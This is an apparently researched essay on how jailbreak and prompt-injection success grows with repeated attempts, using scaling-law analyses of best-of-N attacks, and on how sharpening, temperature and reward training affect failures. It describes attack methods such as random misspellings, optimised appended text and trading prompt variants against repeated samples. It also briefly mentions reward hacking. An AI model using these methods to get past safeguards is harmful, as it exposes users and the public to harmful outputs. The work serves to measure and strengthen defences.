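Much of the recent evidence about repeated attempts concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a web page. In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan found that a strong attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The lower observed rates suggest that some targets were much harder to attack than others.

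Results also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

VentureBeat's article on Claude Opus 4.8 explains that Anthropic has reported both the share of attack attempts on browser agents that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The second measure is closer to what a persistent attacker achieves. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test,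 the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is progress, although the test is not the one used for Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives per-attempt success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. If every target were equally vulnerable, 100 attempts on each would succeed at least once on about 5% of targets with direct attacks and 98% with hidden instructions. If a few weak targets accounted for all the successes, these shares would be far lower.

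*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes the closest recent comparison with random misspelling of harmful requests, a test of fixed text disguises. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, a panel of five judges confirmed 80 harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 from Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Those 17 responses came from at most 17 requests, but this result doesn't show how many more requests would get a harmful response if an attacker tried each one 10,000 times.

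Other attacks did better, and the newest model was not always the safest. Single persuasive messages succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against the later Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. However, Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

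The differences between companies are also large. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes random and expert-guided searches for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The searches found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok and Gemini, expert-guided search found about ten times as many as random search. The 75% threshold counts only attacks that work reliably, so it would exclude most of the prompts that made best-of-N jailbreaking work in 2024, which usually failed when the researchers tried them again.

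Random misspelling is therefore probably a poor way to attack the best-protected models of 2026, but none of these tests repeats the 2024 experiment on those models. Developers could fill this gap by reporting the share of requests for which an attack succeeds within 1, 100 and 10,000 attempts, and how often each successful prompt works again.

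## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

Best-of-N attacks often keep breaking new requests after thousands of attempts, which is odd if each attempt is an independent trial. Let p be the chance that one attempt on a particular harmful request succeeds. If the attacker alters the wording each time, p is the average of p(x) over the altered versions. The chance that the request resists N attempts is

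(1 − p)ᴺ

which falls exponentially. A request with a p of 1% resists 100 attempts 37% of the time and 1,000 attempts about 0.004% of the time. If every request on a list were like this one, 1,000 attempts would break almost all of them. In practice, the share of requests that still resist usually falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of N.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) identified and solved this puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalysed the best-of-N results of Hughes and colleagues, along with a study in which small models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. For each request or problem, the chance of no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Only the average across requests or problems followed a power law.

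This happens because early attempts break the easy requests, so more and more of the remaining requests have a very small p.

### How exponentials average to a power law

Suppose f(p) describes how p is spread over the requests on a list. The share of requests that resist N attempts is

S(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ f(p) dp

When N is large, only requests with a small p contribute, and for these (1 − p)ᴺ is very close to e^(−Np). Suppose also that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) when p is near zero, where C and b are positive constants. Substituting u = Np gives

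S(N) ≈ C·N^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

The integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which is a fixed number for any given b, so the share of surviving requests is a power law in N with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions S(N) can follow a power law at large N only if f(p) has this form near zero.

A rougher argument gives the same result. After N attempts, the attacker has broken nearly every request with p well above 1/N and hardly any with p well below it, so S(N) is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks by the same factor each time 1/N falls tenfold, S(N) follows a power law.

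Other distributions of p across requests give other curves. S(N) falls exponentially if every request has the same p, and it eventually does so if every p is at or above some positive minimum. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack broke that model on every request within the permitted attempts, so none of the requests was extremely resistant.

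### A worked example with the Beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(b−1)·(1 − p)^(c−1), and S(N) then has an exact formula:

S(N) = Γ(b + c)·Γ(c + N) / [Γ(c)·Γ(b + c + N)] ≈ [Γ(b + c) / Γ(c)]·N^(−b)

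With b = 0.5 and c = 1, the average p is 1/3, but 10% of requests have a p below 1% and 1% have a p below 0.01%. The table compares this list with a single request whose p is exactly 1/3.

| Attempts | Share of the Beta list that resists | Chance that a request with p = 1/3 resists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | about 10⁻¹⁷⁶¹ |

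The approximate formula is accurate by 100 attempts, where it gives 8.86% and the exact formula gives 8.83%. From there, each hundredfold increase in attempts cuts the surviving share about tenfold.

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta assumption on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, with 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests. It passed their goodness-of-fit test in nine. They then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with the rule

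S(N) ≈ S(n)·(n/N)^b

where n is the number of attempts already made. If 30% of requests resist 100 attempts and b is 0.4, the rule predicts that about 12% will resist 1,000. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 points for a method that plugs each request's observed success rate into the exponential formula. That simpler method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

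Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fitting the distribution of p works better than drawing a line through the success rates. On artificial data with a known exponent, their version of this approach cut the relative error about tenfold. Their fits to the real jailbreak data are less certain, because attempts on each request stopped at the first success.

The spread of p also explains why one attack can overtake another as attempts accumulate. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini: random misspelling and ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that it appends to the request. In their fits, a single attempt succeeds about 27% of the time with ADV-LLM, which has an exponent of 0.16, and 15% of the time with misspelling, which has an exponent of 0.37. Misspelling had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.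 ADV-LLM fell behind because it worked well on some requests and almost never on others. In both their formula and these results, risk grows faster when the exponent is larger, although Feng and colleagues remark at one point that it grows faster when the exponent is smaller.

### Two quantities that look alike

Papers on this subject plot two different quantities. One is S(N), the share of requests for which no attack has succeeded after N attempts. The other is minus the natural logarithm of the attack success rate, or −log(1 − S(N)). The two are almost equal when S(N) is small. When S(N) is 5%, the second quantity is 0.051, but when S(N) is 90%, it is 2.3.

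Hughes and colleagues fitted their power laws to the second quantity. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted that quantity as 6.296·N^(−0.256), which gives the values below.

| Attempts | −log of the success rate | Success rate | Share that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 1.94 | 14% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 55% | 45% |

The values in the second column fall by the same factor, about 3.3, with each hundredfold increase in attempts, so they form a straight line on logarithmic axes. The share that resists falls by 14% over the first hundredfold increase and by 48% over the next, so its curve bends downwards. A researcher would therefore see a power law when plotting the second column, but not when plotting the share that resists.

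The theorem about p near zero applies once few requests remain unbroken, when the two quantities agree. For Gemini, nearly half of the requests are still unbroken, so the straight line depends on the whole distribution of p and is weak evidence about the most resistant requests.

### Whether the power law lasts

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law can give way to an exponential. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which they had added text optimised to break the model. Their formula for the surviving share at large N is

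S(N) ≈ constant × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where ν is the power-law exponent and e^(−μ) is the chance that one response to the safest request is harmless. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the safest request has a p of 1%, μ is about 0.01. The exponential factor then lowers S(N) by only 10% after ten attempts, but by 63% after 100 and more than 20,000-fold after 1,000.

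The optimised text clearly bent the curve for Llama 3.2 3B. For a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed nearly straight under attack. They suggest that added text shifts probability towards groups of harmful responses, and that after a strong enough shift, no request has only a tiny chance of producing a harmful response. They illustrate this with a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which each response is a string of two symbols. This model shows that the mechanism is possible, but it is much simpler than a language model.

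Biroli disputes both the power law and the reason for the bend. The disagreement about the power law concerns the local exponent, which is the slope of S(N) at a given N on logarithmic axes. Biroli made 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and took one response to each version. Using the labels of the stricter of two automatic judges, the local exponent rose steadily:

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
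|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local exponent | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Ten times as many attempts would cut the surviving share by about a quarter at the first of these exponents and by more than three quarters at the last.

Some drift in the exponent is compatible with a power law, because the local exponent of a Beta distribution also rises before it levels off. The local exponent is roughly b·N/(N + c), so it nears its final value once N is much larger than c. In Feng and colleagues' fits, c was never much above 16, so the exponent would level off at a few hundred attempts, but Biroli's exponent was still rising at 3,000.

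Biroli instead proposes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely small values of p are then rarer than under any power law, and the exponent keeps rising roughly in proportion to log N. Biroli fitted this law, a Beta distribution and a simple power law to results from up to 100 altered prompts per request, then used each to predict S(N) for N up to 10,000. With the stricter judge, the bell-curve predictions for Qwen 2.5 7B were off by about 7% on average, while the Beta and power-law predictions were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.6.

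This is good evidence for a drifting exponent, although it comes mainly from two small Qwen models and one way of altering prompts. Feng and colleagues' results offer some support, because they underestimated the success rate more often than they overestimated it, as would happen if the true exponent keeps rising. Over the tenfold range they tested, however, the Beta distribution was accurate enough for most purposes.

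### Short lists and mistaken judges

Biroli argues that the bend Halder and colleagues report could come from the finite length of the list of requests and need not be a property of the model. Any finite list has a hardest request. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, S(N) is that request's chance of resisting all N attempts divided by the number of requests, so S(N) falls exponentially.

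Testing a longer list of requests can distinguish the two explanations. If an attack leaves no request with a p below 1%, adding requests will not move the bend. If the bend comes from the hardest request on a short list, a longer list will usually contain a harder one, which will move the bend to a larger N. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the bend moved to a larger N as the subsets grew.

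That result applies to Biroli's own data. Biroli's theory does not cover attacks like Halder and colleagues', which optimise their text step by step. Their attack could really have created a minimum p, and their comparison of plain and attacked requests gives some reason to think it did. Repeating their experiment with lists of different lengths would help settle this.

The judge can also produce a bend in S(N). On Qwen 2.5 3B, with Granite Guardian as the judge, S(N) began to fall exponentially after about 111 attempts. When Biroli relabelled the same responses with the stricter HarmBench classifier, the bend did not appear within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law predicted it at about 20,000.

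The human check confirmed only 14% of Granite's flags on this model, but 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. On the 20 hardest requests, two of 97 responses flagged by Granite alone were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to these requests, so each request appeared to have a p of about 1% even if the model almost never complied with it.

The early bend therefore came mostly from the judge. In Halder and colleagues' formula, a constant false-alarm rate has the same effect as a real minimum p. They used Mistral 7B as their judge, and its mistakes could have contributed to the bend they saw.

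### Altered prompts and repeated samples as two budgets

An attacker who alters prompts can also take several responses to each altered version. With N versions and M responses to each, Biroli's formula for the share of requests that resist is

S(N, M) = average over requests of [average over versions of (1 − p(x))ᴹ]ᴺ

The inner average is the chance that one random version resists all M responses. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that N versions all resist.

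When M·p(x) is small for every version, (1 − p(x))ᴹ is close to 1 − M·p(x), and the result depends only on the product NM. An attacker would then do about as well sampling 300 versions once each as sampling 100 versions three times each.

The two budgets stop being interchangeable when M approaches the reciprocal of the highest p(x) that any version can have. By then, a few responses have been enough for the versions with the highest p(x) to succeed, and further responses mostly go to versions with a low p(x). In Biroli's formula for a single version, p = exp(−α − η/T), the highest p(x) is exp(−α), so the limit is about exp(α) responses. For a typical request, this limit is about 15 responses for Gemma 2 9B but fewer than two for Llama 3.1 8B.

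| Chance of success on a typical request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten altered versions, one response each | 39% | 55% |
| One altered version, ten responses | 39% | 28% |

On Llama, an attack that samples 100 responses to one version of a prompt would succeed only about 47% of the time, less often than an attack that samples one response to each of ten versions. For the same total number of responses, using new versions is never less effective than repeating one, but repeating can take less computation because the software can reuse its processing of the prompt.

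Biroli's formula treats η, the part of the barrier that differs between versions, as fixed before the model writes anything. The linear formula that explained 69% of the variation in the logarithm of p(x) supports this, but a correlation does not show that the measured activity affects the outcome. To test this, Biroli adjusted the noise added to prompts for Qwen 2.5 3B so that the linear formula predicted a lower or higher barrier. A small shift in one direction raised the rate of flagged responses from 5.6% to 16.4%, and the opposite shift lowered it to 2.2%. Shifts in random directions left it at about 6%. On Gemma, a similar formula explained only 19% of the variation, partly because Gemma's versions differ less and chance accounts for most of the measured differences.

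Temperature provides another test, because T divides η but not α. Biroli used values fitted at temperature 1 to predict success at four temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. The errors were about four to seven times smaller than with a formula in which temperature affects both barriers. For a request whose highest possible p(x) is 16%, halving the temperature would lower one version's p(x) from 10% to 6% and another's from 1% to 0.06%.

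The formula cannot hold all the way to temperature zero. It would make p(x) go to zero for every version with a barrier above the minimum, but Hughes and colleagues found altered prompts that still made the model fail nearly every time under greedy decoding.

### What the curve reveals about p(x)

The average of p across requests is 1 − S(1), and its variance is S(2) − S(1)². A tester who knew S(N) exactly for every N could work out the whole distribution of p. In practice, measurements near a given N mainly show how many requests have a p around 1/N.

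A tester who makes N attempts cannot distinguish a request with a p far below 1/N from an unbreakable one, such as a request that a filter always blocks. A request with a p of one in ten million has only a 0.1% chance of breaking within 10,000 attempts. When Feng and colleagues extend their formula to include a share of requests with a p of exactly zero, the success rate levels off below 100%. If 10% of requests are unbreakable and the others follow the Beta distribution in the worked example, about 18% of all requests would resist 100 attempts and 10.8% would resist 10,000. A tester who extrapolated from 100 attempts with an exponent of 0.5 would predict that only 1.8% would resist 10,000.

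*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also proposes a curve that levels off, a saturating exponential, to describe how success grows with the attacker's computing resources across four kinds of attack. In terms of attempts, this shape would arise if some requests never succeeded and all the others had the same p. In the other studies p varies widely, so that is unlikely to be exactly true, but the curve could still be a useful summary.

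A curve of attack success against N also cannot show whether failures within a request come from rare prompts or rare samples, just as a test with one response per prompt cannot distinguish models A and B. Testers need to vary both M and N to tell which it is.

The curve also depends on which requests are on the list. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty and because tidy patterns attract more attention from researchers. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to the list, attack, model and judge they used.

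A few requests can determine the shape of the curve at large numbers of attempts. In the Beta example, deleting the 1% of requests with the lowest p (four on a list of 400) would reduce the share that resists 10,000 attempts from 0.89% to 0.14%, and the share that resists 100,000 attempts from 0.28% to about two in 100 million.

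## Why sharper outputs leave failing prompts failing

Lowering the temperature, taking a vote among several responses, and training a model to be more confident can all sharpen its outputs, which means moving probability toward the responses it already favours for a given prompt. Sharpening can nearly eliminate sampling-rare failures, but it usually leaves input-rare failures in place and can make some of them worse.

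The simplest kind of sharpening raises each response's probability to a power a above 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a prompt has only two possible responses and the failing one has probability p, its new probability is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 4, a failure probability of 10% falls to 0.015%, while one of 60% rises to 83.5%.

The formula adjusts each response's probability relative only to other responses to the same prompt, and it never changes their order. The more likely of two responses stays more likely, by a wider margin. Sharpening therefore makes a failure rarer if it was the less likely response, but more common if it was the more likely one. It also has no effect on how often users send each prompt.

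The table shows the effect of the fourth power on models A to D, which all fail on one query in 10,000, and on a new model E. Model E fails 60% of the time on one prompt in 6,000 and never on the rest. The calculation assumes that each prompt has one safe response and one failing response.

| Model | Where it fails | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always, on one prompt in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
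| B | Once in 10,000 samples, on every prompt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| C | 1% of the time, on 1% of prompts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| D | Always on one prompt in a million, once in 10,100 samples on the rest | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| E | 60% of the time, on one prompt in 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 7,200 |

Model D's remaining failures all come from the one prompt that always fails. As a grows, p(x) approaches 0 or 1 on every prompt except those where the two responses are exactly tied, so any failures that remain are input-rare.

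### One failing response against many safe wordings

Real prompts have far more than two possible responses, and sharpening favours the single most likely one, which may be a failure even when safe responses are more likely overall. Suppose one failing response has a probability of 5%, and the other 95% is split evenly among 1,000 safe wordings, at 0.095% each. Squaring these probabilities gives the failing response a weight of 0.0025 and the safe wordings a combined weight of about 0.0009, so the failure probability rises from 5% to 73%.

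In general, if a group of n equally likely responses has a total probability of P, its weight after sharpening is

Pᵃ / nᵃ⁻¹

so the group loses weight if its probability is spread over many wordings. This can also work in favour of safety. If a single refusal has a probability of 40% and 1,000 harmful responses share the other 60%, squaring cuts the failure probability to about 0.2%.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model solving math problems can similarly give the right answer more probability than any single wrong one and still usually be wrong, because the wrong answers are more probable in total. On 250 competition problems, sharpening whole responses raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.8% to 79.2%. Whether a failure's probability is above or below 50% therefore doesn't determine whether sharpening will entrench or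 remove it.

### Sharpening tokens or whole responses

Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this generally gives different results from sharpening whole responses. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all of a token's possible continuations, then raises the total to a power. Whole-response sharpening raises the probability of each complete response to the power before adding, which penalises a token whose possible continuations are all uncertain.

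Potraghloo and colleagues give an example with two-token answers, in which one first token has a less certain continuation than the other. Answers that begin with that token have a combined probability of 21.3% with a power of 2 and 30.8% with a temperature of 1/2. These figures would result, for instance, if that token had a probability of 40% and two equally likely continuations, while the other token had a probability of 60% and continuations with probabilities of 90% and 10%.

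The difference can greatly affect the failure probability. Suppose all 1,000 safe wordings in the example begin with the same token and the failing response begins with another. Halving the temperature then lowers the failure probability from 5% to about 0.3%, because the model first chooses between a token with 95% probability and one with 5%. If every safe wording instead begins with a different token, halving the temperature raises the failure probability to 73%, just as squaring the whole-response probabilities does. Refusals often open with the same few phrases, so lowering the temperature probably helps more often than the whole-response calculation suggests.

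Sampling exactly from the whole-response version is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that several published approximations mostly just pick high-probability responses. They then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. These models beat low-temperature sampling only where the original model was already reasonably well suited to the task. This is as expected, since sharpening can only amplify a model's existing preferences.

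### How reward training can change the favourite

Alignment training is the most important exception, because it can change which response a model favours. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training tries to maximise

average of R(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where R(y) is the reward for response y, π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one. The sum measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, and β sets the penalty for moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one. This gives

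log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

When a prompt has two possible responses, one safe and one failing, reward training multiplies the odds of failure by exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the safe response's reward minus the failing one's. This shifts the log-odds of failure by −Δ/β, which can change their sign. Sharpening multiplies the log-odds by a, which can't change their sign, so a prompt that fails more often than not will continue to do so. The table compares the two methods for a = 4, β = 0.2 and rewards that differ by 1.

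| Original failure probability | After sharpening | Reward prefers the safe response | Reward prefers the failing response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹⁴% | 0.00007% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.015% | 0.07% | 94% |
| 60% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 99.6% |
| 99.99% | almost 100% | 98.5% | almost 100% |

The third row shows a failure that sharpening can't fix. The last column shows that a wrong reward can turn a failure that almost never happened into a fairly common one. For example, if the grader of the first painkiller model also mishandles weights in stones, training will reinforce the wrong dose.

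Talwar and colleagues show that sharpening is equivalent to reward training when the reward is the model's own log-probability multiplied by β(a − 1), because the optimum is then exactly π₀ᵃ after rescaling. In this form of reward training, the model's confidence replaces a judgement of quality.

The optimum also describes the model's behavior only on prompts that training reaches. Training with a correct reward on dosing prompts that give body weight in kilograms may or may not fix the doses when the weight is in stones.

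A model may learn nothing from a prompt even when it is in the training set. Many methods sample a small group of responses to each prompt and compare each response's reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every response in the group fails, all the rewards equal the average, so training favours none of them. With groups of eight, a prompt that fails 99.99% of the time produces a safe response in only about one group in 1,250, and a prompt that fails 0.01% of the time produces a failure equally rarely. This kind of training therefore works directly on prompts where both outcomes are fairly common, and has to generalise to the rest.

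*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a milder collapse even when the reward correctly marks each response as right or wrong. With a weak penalty, the ideal model would keep the original variety among right answers, but real models may be unable to represent that distribution. A model that always gives one right answer gets almost the same reward, so training tends to move toward it. Reward training can therefore change the most likely response and sharpen the distribution at the same time.

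### How much alignment narrows responses

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing with a quantity they call the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If H is the entropy of the whole response, a standard measure of its unpredictability, and N is its length in tokens, then

branching factor = exp(H / N)

A model that always chose evenly among five tokens would have a branching factor of 5. One that always chose between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% would have a branching factor of about 1.4.

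They sampled 50 responses per prompt from original and aligned versions of Llama models, on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. Alignment cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some responses. If those values held for three tokens, the original model would have about 1,700 plausible openings and the aligned one fewer than two. Alignment affected the branching factor much more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

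The training stage that reduced the branching factor most varied between models. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, supervised training reduced it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%, respectively.

One explanation is that alignment mostly steers a model toward narrow ranges of responses it could already produce. To test this, Yang and colleagues had a small aligned model supply single words whenever a large original model had low confidence in its next word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the large model's branching factor dropped quickly. This is reasonable evidence that a few opening words can cause much of the narrowing. But the choice of those words can still change which response the model favours, since a reply that opens with agreement usually continues differently from one that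 opens with an apology.

A model can have a low branching factor and still be unsafe. A model that always gives the same wrong dose has a branching factor of 1, the lowest possible value. Branching factor is also a poor measure of sampling-rare failures. At each step, Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which would exclude most one-in-a-million openings. Even without that cut-off, a token with a probability of 0.01% would barely affect the result.

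Narrowing a model's outputs does make the sampling settings matter less. On science and mathematics questions, moving from mild settings to fully random sampling lowered the accuracy of an aligned 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 78.5% to 75.9%, while the original model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%. The protection is far from complete, since an aligned 8-billion-parameter model still fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

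Unusual text can partly undo the narrowing. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's context with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. In a simulated agent task, news that disrupted part of the plan also raised the branching factor, though less in heavily aligned models. Outputs that are narrow on ordinary prompts may therefore be less narrow on the rare prompts that cause input-rare failures.

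### Refusals across temperatures and seeds

In Larsen's tests of four models on 876 harmful requests, whether a model refused varied less at lower temperatures. Among the five responses to a request at a single temperature, the judge's label varied on an average of 19.4% of requests at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature zero. Across all 20 responses to each request, the label varied on 18.4% of requests for Gemma 3 12B, the most consistent model, and on 26% to 28% for the others.

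Lower temperatures did not clearly make the models safer, since the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that more random responses may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. That is plausible, so the low rate isn't good evidence that high temperatures are safe. But it does show that consistency and safety can move in different directions. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses, and the data support that advice much better for consistency than for safety.

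Many of the changes were also only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with varying labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests about copyrighted text were especially unstable. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. Sharpening matters most on borderline requests like those about copyrighted text, where small differences between prompts determine which response it favours.

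A sample of twenty responses can show only fairly common failures, but Angell and colleagues' larger samples are consistent with the same argument. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B avoided most of the failures that repeated sampling could find. Five requests still failed, however, and anyone who sent one of them would probably get a harmful response nearly every time.

Attackers can also look for such prompts, which is why best-of-N jailbreaking still worked at temperature zero, where Biroli's formula breaks down.

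### A parallel from mathematical reasoning

In similar work on reasoning, researchers have studied whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or mainly makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They use pass@k, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in k tries. Pass@k has the same form as attack success within N attempts, with right answers in place of harmful ones.

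Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning raised success on the first try but lowered it when models had many tries. On one set of training problems, single-try success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. On another benchmark, training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with a rate of zero. If a wrong answer counts as a failure, p(x) moved toward 0 on some prompts and toward 1 on others, as expected from sharpening.

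Raising the trained model's temperature until its responses were as varied as the original's did not restore the lost solutions. Training had therefore done more than reduce randomness, and a user could not simply reverse it by changing the settings.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave one trained model and its original version up to thousands of tries on each of 3,404 questions. The trained model solved 48 that the original had not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-try success from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 tries, so this large practical gain came on problems that the original could already solve.

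Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that training cannot go further. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, they found that ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but that larger losses elsewhere hid these gains. They blame continued training on problems the model already solves. A problem with a success rate of one in eight is almost certain to yield a right answer within 256 tries, so more training on it can't improve pass@256, but it still narrows the range of the model's responses.

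Training only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. The training penalised every wrong answer directly instead of comparing it with the group average, so the model still learned from these problems. Penalising the answers a model currently favours is almost the opposite of sharpening. The researchers then developed a method that gives most weight to such problems. The table compares it with GRPO, a standard method that uses group averages.

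| Model | MATH-500, one try | MATH-500, 256 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column are two or three problems each way.

Other methods add information that the model's own attempts don't provide. Cai and colleagues gave models a few worked solutions to problems at or beyond the limit of what the models could solve, then resumed reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 percentage points above the original models', while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes starting with partial credit for each test a response passes. Full success stayed below 1% for about 450 further training steps,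 then rose abruptly to nearly 100% on tasks the original model had never solved.

Some studies report gains without such help. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images learned to solve about 10% of mazes of a type that the original model never solved in 512 tries. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. Wu and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule. Their main models were trained for unusually long, and on two benchmarks, gains seen partway through training had become losses by the end.

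Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore often acts much like sharpening, but this results from how developers run it, not from a fixed limit. The parallel between mathematics and safety is also imperfect. A model may find it almost impossible to produce a hard proof by chance, whereas most models can easily produce a refusal, so safety training should more often find a safe response to reinforce. But a program can check a mathematical answer much more reliably than a judge can recognise harm.

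### Retries and majority voting

Sharpening can also happen after training, when software combines several responses. Suppose an app asks a model the same question twice and repeats this until the two answers agree. The chance that both answers are y is π(y)², so this rule produces the squared distribution over answers. If a model gives a particular wrong dose 10% of the time and the right one otherwise, the rule reduces the error rate to 1.2%. If it gives the wrong dose 60% of the time, the rule raises the error rate to 69%. Requiring four matching answers changes these error rates to 0.015% and 83.5%, the figures from the start of this section.

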